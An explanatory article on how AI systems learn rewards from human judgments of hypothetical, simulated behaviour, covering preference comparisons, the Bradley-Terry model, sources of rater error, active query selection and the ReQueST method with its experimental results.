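# Whether human judgments of hypothetical AI behaviour predict judgments of the real thing

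## What it means to judge behaviour that has not happened

Engineers teach many AI systems what people want by asking people to judge behaviour. A person compares two short videos of a simulated robot, or two answers from a chatbot, and says which is better. In most such work, the system has already produced the behaviour before anyone judges it. A smaller and more cautious line of research asks people to judge hypothetical behaviour, which is shown or described to them but which no system has carried out in the real setting. They may watch a video generated by a learned simulator, a neural network trained on recordings to predict what happens next (also called a world model or dynamics model). The AI system learns from these judgments before it acts in the world. This approach assumes that people would judge the real behaviour the same way.

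### How verdicts become a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Nobody has a suitable formula for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, but most people can recognise a clean table. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore asked people only to recognise good behaviour, and used their judgments to train a neural network to calculate the reward.

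Their procedure is a loop that starts with an untrained system moving about in a game or a physics simulation. A program cuts its movements into clips one or two seconds long and sends them in pairs to a contractor, who picks the better clip, calls the two equal or declines to compare them. Each clip shows a trajectory, a sequence of situations and actions, and each request for a comparison is called a query. A neural network called the reward model then learns to give every moment a number, so that the clips people preferred have higher totals. The system trains on those numbers, which changes its behaviour and produces new clips to compare. Contractors needed three to five seconds for a typical query. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which no reward function existed, with 900 queries in less than an hour.

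A reward model can also learn from scores that people give to one behaviour at a time. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Developers of language models now use the same method, but people compare two answers to one prompt instead of two clips.

### Why show something that no system has done

The backflipping robot fell over many times before it learned, but the falls did no harm because they happened in a physics simulation. Outside a simulation, such failures do harm. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) gives the examples of a mobile robot that drives into a ditch and a system that writes an embarrassing email to one's boss. If people can judge only what a system has already done, it must do something harmful before they can teach it not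 to. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a car that has to drive off a cliff to learn not to. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with the example of a car and a post.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2020) introduced ReQueST, a method that avoids the need for a real crash. The crash happens in a learned simulator, a person judges it, and the system trains on that judgment.

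Another reason to judge hypothetical behaviour is that some situations are rare. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) reports nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles, but it still built a learned simulator to generate events its fleet has never observed, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Engineers can also replay a recorded drive with a change, for instance to find out whether a car that yielded could safely have gone ahead. Waymo uses the simulator to prepare and test its driving software. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo dataset in which people judge driving that never took place, in situations so unusual that they make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving. Raters look at a recorded moment when something has just gone wrong, such as a scooter falling over ahead. A motion-prediction model proposes possible paths for the next five seconds, and the raters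 choose three and score each from 0 to 10, without any car having to drive them.

### Three sources of error

Depiction error is a difference between the behaviour shown on the screen and what would happen in reality, as when wide-angle photographs make a small flat look roomy. The Waymo raters can step forward in time to see how each proposed path would meet the surrounding traffic, but the other cars only repeat what they did in the recording. A reasonable path can therefore look like a near miss because another driver doesn't brake as they would have in reality, and a bad path can look fine because a driver who would have been startled into swerving stays in lane. Some researchers try to reduce depiction error directly. *RENEW* (2026) uses human comparisons to make the learned simulator more faithful, whereas other work uses them to define the task.

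Hypothetical bias is the difference between the answers people give when nothing depends on them and the choices they make when something does. In surveys about money, people often name a higher sum than they later pay. Similarly, most people have agreed to help a friend move and then felt less willing on the day. A rater watching a clip of a car overtaking tightly may approve of the manoeuvre, yet reach for the door handle as a passenger in the same car. These two reactions would differ even if the clip were accurate in every detail.

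Foresight error is a judge's wrong prediction of what a behaviour will lead to. For example, someone buys a house an hour from work after walking through every room and driving the route, but misjudges how the drive will feel by the second winter. The house is as it looked and the money is real, so neither of the other errors is present.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A more realistic simulator reduces depiction error but does not make raters answer more carefully. Attaching real consequences to their answers helps with hypothetical bias. To address foresight error, researchers can show longer clips or ask again once the results are known. The boundaries between these errors can shift with the instructions, though. If Waymo told its raters to allow for other drivers' reactions, they would have to imagine those reactions, and a wrong guess would count as foresight error.

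Foresight error also affects judgments of real behaviour, because a two-second recording of a real robot leaves out what happened next, just as a simulated one does. Christiano and colleagues found that their system never got past the first level of the game Q*bert with human feedback, and they suspect that short clips of the game were confusing to judge. Rahtz and colleagues' one stated assumption is that a person can recognise when a trajectory contains an unsafe state or is heading towards one, and the latter requires foresight.

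Many experiments replace the person with a simulated labeller, a program that uses a known reward function to answer queries. The program has nothing at stake, whether the behaviour is hypothetical or real, and it doesn't guess about the future. These experiments can therefore show how depiction error affects training, but not how the other two errors do.

### Same score, same order, same behaviour

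Hypothetical judgments can "predict" real ones in several senses. Suppose that raters give a simulated left turn 7 out of 10. In the strictest sense, they would also give the real turn a 7. In a looser sense, they would only have to rank the real turns in the same order as the simulated ones. If they prefer the simulated left turn to a simulated U-turn, they would prefer the real left turn to the real U-turn. Designers usually care about a third sense, in which a system trained on the hypothetical judgments behaves as it would have if people had judged real behaviour.

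Identical scores for every possible behaviour would settle all three questions, but they are not necessary. Many different reward functions can fit the same set of verdicts. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that it does not matter which of these functions the reward model has learned, as long as they all lead to the same result in the intended application.

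Ranking outcomes correctly is easier than scoring them correctly, but a correct ranking may not be enough to produce the right behaviour. Suppose a self-driving car is stuck behind a slow truck. Getting boxed in while overtaking is worth 0, staying behind the truck is worth 1, and a clean pass is worth 3. If overtaking works half the time, it is worth 1.5 on average, so the car should try it. If raters overvalue patience and give staying behind the truck a 2, the order of the three outcomes stays the same, and a check of pairwise preferences would find perfect agreement. But a car trained on these scores never overtakes, because 2 is more than 1.5.

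*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces this problem to the fact that researchers fit the reward function to comparisons but then use it to train a system. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can still make training extremely slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the language model is likely to produce. A less accurate reward model with wider gaps between those scores can do better.

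Judgments also need to cover the behaviour that later occurs. When Christiano and colleagues collected verdicts only at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal. Their system for the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. The early verdicts were correct, because they came from a simulated labeller that knew the true score, but they did not cover the kind of play that the system later developed.

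### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Reward models mostly learn from comparisons through one equation, the Bradley-Terry formula. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalised it in 1952. It assumes that each behaviour has a hidden value and that people usually, though not always, pick the one with the higher value. If A and B stand for the two values, then

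P(a person prefers A to B) = e^A / (e^A + e^B) = 1 / (1 + e^(B − A))

where e is about 2.718. Equal values give 50%, and as the gap grows the chance approaches 100%. Chess players know the idea from Elo ratings, in which the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other. For a clip, the value is the sum of the rewards over all its moments. Training searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

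Suppose the real values are 1.0 for behaviour A and 0.5 for behaviour B. The table shows the result if people judged the real behaviour, then the result under each of three kinds of error.

| What the judges respond to | A | B | A − B | Chance of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real values | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Both values 2 too high | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Both values doubled | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 73% |
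| B alone 1 too high | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 38% |

Only the difference enters the formula, so an error that raises both values equally drops out. Perhaps every simulated road is dry and sunny, or the raters are in a generous mood. As long as the effect is the same for A and B, the comparisons come out as they would have in reality. (The clips must also be equally long. A surplus of 0.1 per frame adds 2.5 to a clip of 25 frames and 5 to a clip of 50.)

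Doubling every value keeps behaviours in the same order but makes people look more decisive than they would be. This is often harmless, because the best behaviour remains the best. It can matter for language models, because developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves too far away from the original. If the rewards double while the penalty stays the same, the model moves further from the original.

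The last row shows the dangerous case. If tyres never skid in a simulator, slow cornering (A) looks as it should, but fast cornering (B) looks better than it is. Most people then prefer B, and more queries do not correct the error. After ten thousand queries, about 3,800 answers favour A, and the reward model ranks B higher with great confidence. Hypothetical bias can have the same effect if people at a desk are bolder than passengers, because boldness raises the value of fast cornering but not of slow cornering.

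Errors cancel in comparisons only if they affect all the behaviours equally. An average rate of agreement can almost completely hide an error that affects only one kind of behaviour. Among 100 behaviours there are 4,950 pairs, and each behaviour appears in 99 of them. If a flaw in the simulator moves the worst behaviour to the top of the ranking and leaves the order of the rest unchanged, hypothetical and real preferences still agree on 98% of pairs, but a system trained towards the highest score will do the worst thing on the list.

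The formula is a simplification. Some preferences run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and Fang and colleagues point out that no set of hidden values can reproduce them. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether a true numerical value exists at all, beyond the order of preference, if comparisons are the only evidence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the model a useful approximation that often works well, which seems about right. The "real values" in the table are best read as a compact description of how people would choose.

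### When a score has to clear a bar

Many safety decisions involve no comparison. Someone has to decide whether a car may drive at all, and the better of two behaviours may still be too dangerous. If "safe enough" means a value of at least 2, the real values of 1.0 and 0.5 both fail. The shared error of 2 raises them to 3.0 and 2.5, so both pass. The chance of preferring A is 62% with or without the error, so no number of comparisons could reveal it.

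On Waymo's rating scale, a path needs at least 6 points to count as safe and feasible. Raters start each path at 10, then take off two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and one point for needless braking or inefficiency. Suppose two paths deserve a 5 and a 4, but raters miss one safety fault in each because the traffic is replayed. The paths would score 7 and 6, so their ranking would be correct but both unsafe paths would pass.

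Comparisons alone cannot establish the threshold for acceptability, because adding a constant to every value leaves all the predictions unchanged. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, set this threshold by letting the judge reject every option. They assign rejection a value of zero, so a positive score means acceptable and a negative score means not good enough. In their experiments with language models, a system that could decline to answer on this basis returned 70% fewer unacceptable answers than one that always returned its highest-scoring candidate.

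The outside option gives the scale a zero point, but it does not correct errors in what the judge sees. A judge would accept a behaviour with a real value of −1 about 27% of the time. If the simulator makes every behaviour look better by 2 but leaves the value of rejecting at zero, the judge accepts it 73% of the time. The error no longer cancels and appears in the data as a high approval rate. Good behaviour could produce the same rate, so someone has to collect verdicts on the real behaviour to tell the two apart.

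## Synthesised digits and trajectories that people found hard to judge

When a program composes its own queries, some may have no clear answer. Kevin Lang and Eric Baum reported this problem in 1992, after trying to teach a computer to recognise handwritten digits. They had a learning algorithm generate images and asked people to label them. According to *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997), a typical image was a random-looking blur halfway between, say, a 5 and a 7. People labelled such images very inconsistently, and the attempt failed.

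### Why the algorithm produced blurs

Lang and Baum's algorithm relied on membership queries, in which the algorithm presents an item, possibly one it composed itself, and someone answers whether the item belongs to a class, such as the class of 5s. Baum and Lang had already described the method in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*. The method builds a neural network from units that each divide the space of possible inputs in two with a flat boundary, so the task is to find these boundaries.

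The algorithm starts with two examples that have different labels. The label must change somewhere on the straight line between them, so the algorithm queries the midpoint. If the midpoint has the same label as the first example, the change lies in the half nearer the second, and the next query is the middle of that half. Ten queries narrow the location to about a thousandth of the original distance. The algorithm then finds more points on the same boundary until it has as many as the input has dimensions, and calculates the boundary from them.

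For digits, the line between a 5 and a 7 is a series of blends. The first query is an even mixture of the two, and later ones close in on the blend at which a 5 turns into a 7. This is like guessing a number between 1 and 100 by first asking whether it is above 50. No other sequence of yes-or-no questions narrows the range faster, but the method only works if the person answering has a definite boundary between a 5 and a 7.

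When a program gave the answers, Baum and Lang's method learned functions of 100 and 200 inputs to 99% accuracy in an hour and a half, whereas standard training got stuck at about 90% after 150 hours. Freund, Seung and colleagues doubted how far such successes would generalise, because each applied to one particular class of concepts.

People have no precise point at which they stop seeing a 5 and start seeing a 7. Suppose they reliably see a 5 when a blend is at least 70% 5, reliably see a 7 when it is at most 30% 5, and guess in between. The search then ends somewhere between 30% and 70%, depending on the guesses, and further queries only add decimal places to an arbitrary number. The algorithm looks for its other points close to the first one, so errors of this size can tilt the calculated boundary in almost any direction.

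Nobody had written the blur and meant it as a 5 or a 7, so there was no real verdict for the hypothetical one to match. Depiction error does not explain the failure, because people saw the blur exactly as the algorithm had composed it. Nor does foresight error, because labelling the blur required no prediction, or hypothetical bias, because paying people to be more careful would not have helped much. Reddy and colleagues later used synthesised digits again to test ReQueST, but with a simulated labeller, which doesn't have this difficulty.

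### Letting people answer "I don't know"

Angluin and colleagues started from Lang and Baum's failure and developed a mathematical theory of imperfect answers. In their "limited" membership query, the person either answers correctly or says "I don't know". They assume the worst case, where an adversary chooses which items go unanswered, up to a fixed limit. In one version, the finished system may label those items either way without penalty, on the reasoning that if a person can't tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, it doesn't matter what the system calls it.

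That is sensible for digits but riskier for behaviour, because a rater may be unable to tell whether a car has left a cyclist enough room even when only one answer is acceptable.

Angluin and colleagues also studied "malicious" queries, to which some of the answers are wrong. They proved that any class of concepts that an algorithm can learn efficiently despite wrong answers can also be learned efficiently despite "I don't know". They left the converse open, but found a class for which wrong answers make the number of queries grow far faster. This is a good argument for letting raters decline to answer, as Christiano and colleagues did with their video clips. Asking the same question again removes errors that occur independently each time, but it doesn't help here because the theory assumes that the person makes the same mistake every time.

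Angluin and Slonim found, in *Randomly Fallible Teachers*, that an algorithm can learn certain logical rules exactly even when half of its membership queries are expected to go unanswered. Their model assumes that answers are missing at random, but people's uncertainty clusters around the boundary, where an algorithm like Lang and Baum's makes most of its queries. Angluin and colleagues' adversarial model allows such clusters, but as a result their algorithms tolerate a much lower rate of missing answers.

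### Choosing real examples instead of composing them

*Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) describes selective sampling, a method that draws unlabelled examples from the real world instead of composing them, and requests labels only for those still in doubt. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner had published a first version in 1990, before Lang and Baum reported their failure. They were concerned that made-up examples might differ too much from the ones a system would encounter in use. Their method trains two neural networks on the labels collected so far. One network accepts as little as possible as a member of the class, and the other accepts as much as possible. The program requests a label for a new example only if the two networks disagree about it, and otherwise discards it.

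Selective sampling suits tasks such as speech recognition, where recordings are plentiful but labelling is slow. Cohn and colleagues tested it on predicting whether an electrical grid is secure under a given load. Networks trained on 2,500 random examples made errors in 4.82% of cases. When selective sampling chose 2,000 of the 2,500 examples, the rate fell to 4.21%. A calculation supplied the labels, so the experiment measured how efficiently the method learns, but not whether people could answer its queries.

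Real examples can be ambiguous too, and selective sampling tends to pick the ambiguous ones. But the person who scrawled a digit on an envelope meant a particular digit, and the rest of the address may show which. However, real examples include only what has already happened, so recorded driving cannot supply a crash that has never occurred. Despite this limit, some later work on robots selects its preference queries from existing recordings, which removes the need for an accurate simulator.

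### Driving trajectories made to order

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) went back to composing queries in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, to learn how people would like a car to drive. Sadigh explains in her doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), that people can show a car how they drive, but not how they want it to drive. She adds that composed queries can cover situations that are rare in ordinary driving data, such as a choice between two bad outcomes.

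Each query fixes a scenario, which consists of the starting positions and the movements of another car. The person then compares two trajectories for their own car in that scenario. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as speed and distance from the other car:

R(trajectory) = w · Φ(trajectory)

Here Φ lists the totals of the features over the trajectory, and w lists how much the person cares about each. Learning the reward means finding w. At first, every possible w is equally plausible. After each answer, the program lowers the probability of the values of w that fit the answer poorly. It does this with the Bradley-Terry formula, so one careless answer doesn't rule anything out.

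The program chooses each query by adjusting the starting situation and the cars' movements until it finds the pair of trajectories that should rule out the most possible weights, whichever answer the person gives. This rule is called volume removal. In a driving simulation, it learned the desired reward faster than methods that did not actively choose their queries or did not synthesise them.

### How a good score can produce a useless query

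In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) identify a flaw in volume removal. With two options, the rule gives its highest score to any pair for which the program assigns equal probability to both answers. Two copies of the same clip meet this condition. Bıyık and colleagues proved that such a pair is an optimal solution, although the answer provides no information. They argue that volume removal works in practice only because the search usually gets stuck on some other pair first.

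Even when the clips differ, the difference may be too small for people to judge. Suppose a household robot could reach for a plate at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second, and the program has no information about which speed its owner prefers. Volume removal would have the owner choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would eliminate half the possible speeds, but hardly anyone could see the difference.

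Bıyık and colleagues proposed to choose the pair with the highest information gain instead:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the person's preferences were known

The first term is high when the program can't predict the answer, and the second is high when even the person might answer either way. Subtracting the second term from the first favours queries that are hard for the program to predict but easy for the person to answer.

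Suppose a car's owner is equally likely to prefer fast or cautious driving. The table gives the scores of four possible pairs under both rules. One bit is the information in a fair coin toss.

| Pair of clips | Chance that a fast driver picks the first | Chance that a cautious driver picks the first | Volume removal score | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one clip | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |
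| Slightly different speeds | 55% | 45% | 0.50 | 0.01 bits |
| Clearly different speeds | 95% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.71 bits |
| A clean drive and a crash | 95% | 95% | 0.10 | 0 bits |

Volume removal correctly rejects the last pair, to which everyone gives the same answer. But it can't distinguish between the other three, because it scores only how unpredictable the answer is. An answer can be unpredictable because the program has too little information about the person or because the person is guessing. The question is worth asking only in the first case. Lang and Baum's algorithm had a similar flaw. A query at the midpoint is the most informative if the answer is reliable, but it can also be the hardest for a person to answer.

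### Tests with people

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules in user studies. Fifteen people judged pairs in two simulations, one of driving and one of a robot that tosses an object into baskets. Twelve judged movements of a real robot with an arm, the Fetch. Each participant answered 30 queries, 15 from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced each one.

In all three settings, people found the pairs chosen by information gain easier to judge than those chosen by volume removal (p < 0.005, meaning that if the rules were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance in fewer than 1 in 200 studies). Volume removal also produced several pairs that participants could not tell apart, which information gain avoided. This difference was statistically significant in the two simulations. At the end, participants in the simulations watched one trajectory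 optimised for each of the two learned rewards and significantly preferred the one based on information gain (p < 0.05).

The groups were small, and before the queries began, the researchers asked participants to rank the relevant features in plain language so that they would answer more consistently. Raters without this preparation might find both kinds of pair harder. Information gain also depends on a formula for how people choose, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as that formula. If the formula overestimates how well people can see a difference, the program will again select pairs that look alike to them.

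Bıyık and colleagues extend the formula to allow an "About Equal" answer by adding a number for the smallest difference that people notice. When this number is 1, the formula predicts that people will answer "About Equal" 46% of the time if the two trajectories have the same value, and 10% of the time if the values differ by 3. In experiments with simulated users, the option reduced the number of wrong answers. It especially helped volume removal, because identical trajectories no longer received the best score, but learning was still faster with information gain.

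Another approach is to ask people more about each pair. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) reports a laboratory study in which participants compared driving styles and answered questions about individual features of the driving. They preferred the resulting car to one trained on comparisons alone, and had a better experience training it.

In a later study, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) asked 15 people to train a Fetch robot to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. Each person trained it once with five demonstrations, and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons chosen by volume removal. They then watched the real robot attempt the task in a new layout, and most thought it did better after training with comparisons (p < 0.05). The demonstrations were a weak baseline, though, because many people struggled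 to steer the arm with a keyboard. Participants did not find the comparisons significantly easier to use, partly because the program took about 45 seconds to generate each one. One participant found it "tricky" to work out what they were being asked.

Even a clear and consistent answer may not match what a person would do. Sadigh notes in her thesis that the preferences people express in comparisons can differ from the reward they pursue in practice. She calculated how much this could matter when an autonomous car uses a learned reward to predict a human driver. In a simulated intersection, the cars could collide if the learned reward was off by more than 0.025. In a simulated lane change, the limit was 0.11. Based on 100 human comparisons, she set the likely error at up to 0.1, which is within the limit for the lane change but four times the limit for the intersection. But those 100 answers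 were also judgments of trajectories on a screen, so she could not tell from them how the same person would drive.

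## ReQueST: learning a reward from synthesised behaviour

Sadigh and colleagues could compose driving queries because they already had a formula for how the cars move and a short list of features that might matter to a driver. Many tasks have neither. For example, an engineer can't write down how every pixel of a camera image will change when a robot turns, or list in advance which features of an image indicate danger. Reddy and colleagues designed ReQueST (short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation") to learn both from data. Some of its neural networks learn from recordings how the world responds to actions, and others learn from labels which situations people want.

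### From recordings to a working agent

The method starts with recordings of the environment, which can show random movements or safe demonstrations by an expert, according to Leike and Reddy. The program fits two models to these recordings, and together they form the learned simulator. A generative model learns which starting situations are plausible, and a dynamics model learns to predict the next situation from the current one and an action. For a video game, one network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, another predicts how the list will change, and a decoder turns the prediction back into a picture.

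The program then synthesises a trajectory and shows it to a user, who labels every step as good, unsafe or neutral. In a simple navigation task, a step inside the goal is good, a step inside a trap is unsafe, and everything else is neutral. Labelling each step gives the reward model more information than a single comparison of two clips, but it is more work for the user, because a clip of 50 steps needs 50 labels. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) object to this burden and ask users to compare whole trajectories instead.

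ReQueST's reward model consists of several neural networks (four in the navigation task), each of which estimates how likely a step is to be good, neutral or unsafe. Each label has a fixed reward, and the predicted reward is the average of these rewards, weighted by the labels' probabilities. If the penalty for unsafe steps is large, a small risk can cancel out a good chance of success. For example, if good is worth 1, neutral 0 and unsafe −10, a step with a 50% chance of being good, a 45% chance of being neutral and a 5% chance of being unsafe has a predicted reward of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

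After each round of labels, the program retrains the networks and uses them to synthesise new trajectories. The cycle continues until the user is satisfied with the reward model, and an agent acts in the real environment only after that. The agent plans its actions rather than learning by trial and error. At every step it simulates many possible sequences of actions, picks the one with the highest predicted reward, carries out its first action and plans again.

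The same simulator therefore produces the queries and guides the agent. Labelling single steps makes the labels somewhat less vulnerable to depiction error, because a picture of a robot in a ditch should be labelled "unsafe" even if the simulator was wrong about how the robot got there. But when the agent plans, an error such as underestimating how far the robot slides on wet grass can still land it in the ditch, even if its reward model is perfect.

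### Four reasons to ask

To compose a query, the program searches for the trajectory with the highest value of

J(trajectory) + λ × log p(trajectory)

J measures how useful the labels would be, p is the probability of the trajectory according to the learned simulator, and λ sets how much that probability counts. The search uses gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each part of the trajectory would affect the total, adjusts all the parts at once, and repeats.

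To find out exactly how useful a label would be, the program would have to retrain the reward model on every possible answer and check how much the agent improved. That would take far too long, so Reddy and colleagues use four simpler measures for J and synthesise separate trajectories for each.

Uncertainty is high where the networks in the reward model disagree with one another, even if each network's own prediction is decisive. If all four networks give a step a 50% chance of being good and a 50% chance of being unsafe, they agree, so there is no reason to ask for a label. If two give it a 100% chance of being good and the other two give it a 100% chance of being unsafe, the average prediction is the same, but a label would show which two are wrong. Bıyık and colleagues' information gain uses the same distinction, but their formula also includes a model of how people answer, and ReQueST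 has no equivalent. Its networks can disagree sharply about a picture that nobody could label, because none of them has been trained on anything like it.

Selecting for high predicted reward shows the user the behaviour that the reward model currently scores highest. An agent trained to maximise this reward would attempt something similar, so the user can correct a mistaken high score before the agent acts on it.

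Minimising predicted reward produces the behaviour that the reward model rates worst. This supplies examples of unsafe states, which may be scarce in ordinary behaviour. If the user finds nothing wrong with the behaviour, it also reveals that the reward model rates harmless behaviour too low.

The novelty criterion favours trajectories unlike those the user has already labelled, whatever their predicted reward. It complements the uncertainty measure, which can miss errors when networks trained on the same labels confidently make the same mistake about an unlabelled region.

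Leike and Reddy show the trajectories these measures produce in the video game Car Racing once the reward model is fully trained. In the trajectory that maximises uncertainty, the car drives to the edge of the road and slows down. In the one with the highest predicted reward, it follows the road round a bend, and in the one with the lowest, it leaves the road as quickly as possible. In the most novel trajectory, the car stands still.

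Reddy and colleagues also removed the measures one at a time. Each measure's contribution depended on the task and on how many labels the program had already collected, so no single measure could replace the other three in every case.

### How far a query may depart from reality

The probability p measures how plausible the starting situation is and how plausibly each situation follows from the last, given the action. It does not include how likely anyone would be to choose that action. Deliberately driving a car into a wall therefore doesn't lower p, as long as the car hits the wall the way the simulator predicts. If p did include the likelihood of actions, the search would avoid many of the dangerous trajectories it needs to show.

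Suppose the program is choosing among three driving trajectories with the values of J and log p in the table. Each drop of 1 in log p makes a trajectory about 2.7 times less probable, so the impossible jump in the last row is roughly 180 million times less probable than the ordinary drive in the first.

| Trajectory | J | log p | Total if λ = 0 | Total if λ = 0.1 | Total if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
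| The car starts on the road and stays there | 0.1 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| The car starts half off the road, which is rare in the recordings | 0.6 | −3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −2.4 |
| The car jumps from the road to the grass between two frames | 0.9 | −20 | 0.9 | −1.1 | −19.1 |

When λ is 0, the program ignores realism and selects the impossible jump as its query. At 0.1, it selects the unusual but possible start. At 1, it selects the ordinary drive, which is realistic but not very informative. As λ grows without limit, the program considers only trajectories that match the simulator's predictions and uses J only to choose among them.

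Reddy and colleagues tried a range of values, including zero and infinity, and the best one differed from task to task. A designer can test them all with a simulated labeller, but with people each new value would require a new set of labels. The experiments may also favour values that are too low for human users, because a program can label physically impossible trajectories as easily as realistic ones. Such trajectories can make more informative queries, but they might confuse a person.

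This was a practical problem in Car Racing, where some synthesised queries were incomprehensible. Reddy and colleagues had to change how the method composed them before a person could have made sense of the images. A likely reason is that the decoder draws a picture for any list of numbers, even one that matches no image in the recordings, and a search for the highest score can easily find such lists. Lang and Baum's digits had failed in much the same way, although their algorithm blended real images, while ReQueST searches a space that a neural network has learned.

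A later paper, *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024), deals with the same trade-off by treating two kinds of uncertainty differently. Its program looks for trajectories that the possible reward functions score differently, because an answer there is informative. But it avoids trajectories for which its dynamics models make different predictions about what would happen next, because the recordings probably contain too little evidence to simulate them well. In a small test problem, performance dropped when the program no longer avoided these hard-to-simulate trajectories. This approach gives users more believable queries, but fewer about unfamiliar situations, some of which may be the dangerous ones.

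### Digits, a trap and a racing car

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on three tasks. In each, the agent learned in a training environment and then had to perform in a test environment where it started in different situations. They compared ReQueST with methods that collect labels only on behaviour from the training environment, produced either at random or by an agent pursuing the reward it has learned so far.

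The simplest task was to classify handwritten digits, which required no planning of action sequences. The test included digits that never appeared in the training environment. ReQueST could still generate queries about them because its generative model had been trained on images of all ten digits, whereas the comparison methods had no way to obtain labels for the missing ones. The experiment shows that synthesising queries is useful when the generative model's training data covers more than the training environment does. It is weaker evidence that the method can handle something that is also new to the generative model.

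The navigation task takes place on a square with a trap towards the upper right. In training, the agent starts in the lower left corner, close to the goal. In the test, it starts in the upper right corner and has to get past the trap. An agent that collects its own data in training finds the goal almost at once and has no reason to cross the square, so its user never gets to label the trap. ReQueST can synthesise a position anywhere on the square, including inside the trap.

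ReQueST's reward model recognised 100% of the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents trained on real rollouts, which are trajectories carried out in the environment, failed 75% of the time. Leike and Reddy's charts show ReQueST's agent reaching the goal in about 60 to 80% of the tests once it had enough labels. Since it hardly ever crashed, most of the remaining tests must have ended with the agent neither at the goal nor in the trap. That is the right kind of failure for a safety method, but the agent does not yet reach the goal reliably.

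This is the paper's clearest safety result, but also the one that depended least on the simulator. Reddy and colleagues programmed the rules of movement instead of learning them from recordings, and each query was only one step long, so errors could not build up over a long simulated trajectory. The labeller had to judge only whether a point lay inside a circle. The experiment isolates the benefit of choosing which queries to ask, but gives little evidence about the effects of an inaccurate simulator.

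Car Racing is a harder test because the program has to learn the images and the dynamics. The agent earns reward by driving over new patches of road and has to stay off the grass. ReQueST's agent reached a peak reward of nearly 1,700 in Leike and Reddy's chart, while the comparison methods stayed below 1,000. The game has simple physics and no other cars. Leike and Reddy suggest 3D environments with more realistic physics and other agents for further work.

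ReQueST keeps the agent out of danger while it learns the reward, but its simulator has to learn from recordings, and Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that the system may visit unsafe states while these are being made. A robot moving at random can fall into a ditch, but if an expert carefully avoids ditches, the simulator has no examples of what falling into one looks like. Recordings of past accidents would help, as would a simulator already trained on many other environments. A team with neither has to accept either some risk during recording or a simulator that depicts the most important states poorly.

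### When real behaviour teaches as much

The navigation result depends on the change of starting point. When Reddy and colleagues used the same environment for training and testing, labels on real trajectories worked at least as well as labels on synthesised ones. Without a change of conditions, an agent's own behaviour already covers the situations it will face later, and real trajectories contain no depiction error.

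Pace and colleagues compared the same alternatives in a different way. They counted how many comparisons a method needs before the resulting agent comes within 20 points of the best possible performance, on a scale from 0 to 100. One method asks about recorded behaviour and picks the pairs it is least certain about. Their own method asks about behaviour from a learned simulator, and a third asks about behaviour carried out in the true environment. (The true environments were computer programs as well, including a medical simulation of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.)

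| Environment | Recorded behaviour | Behaviour from the learned simulator | Behaviour in the true environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid world | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four connected rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Simulated running robot | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Simulated sepsis patients | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Synthesised behaviour always required fewer comparisons than recorded behaviour, but never fewer than behaviour in the true environment. For the sepsis patients, it required three times as many as the true environment did. Part of this gap arises because a method that acts in the true environment keeps learning how that environment works, an advantage unrelated to the queries themselves. Better recordings narrow the gap. In the small test problem, a larger set made the learned simulator more accurate and reduced the number of comparisons needed.

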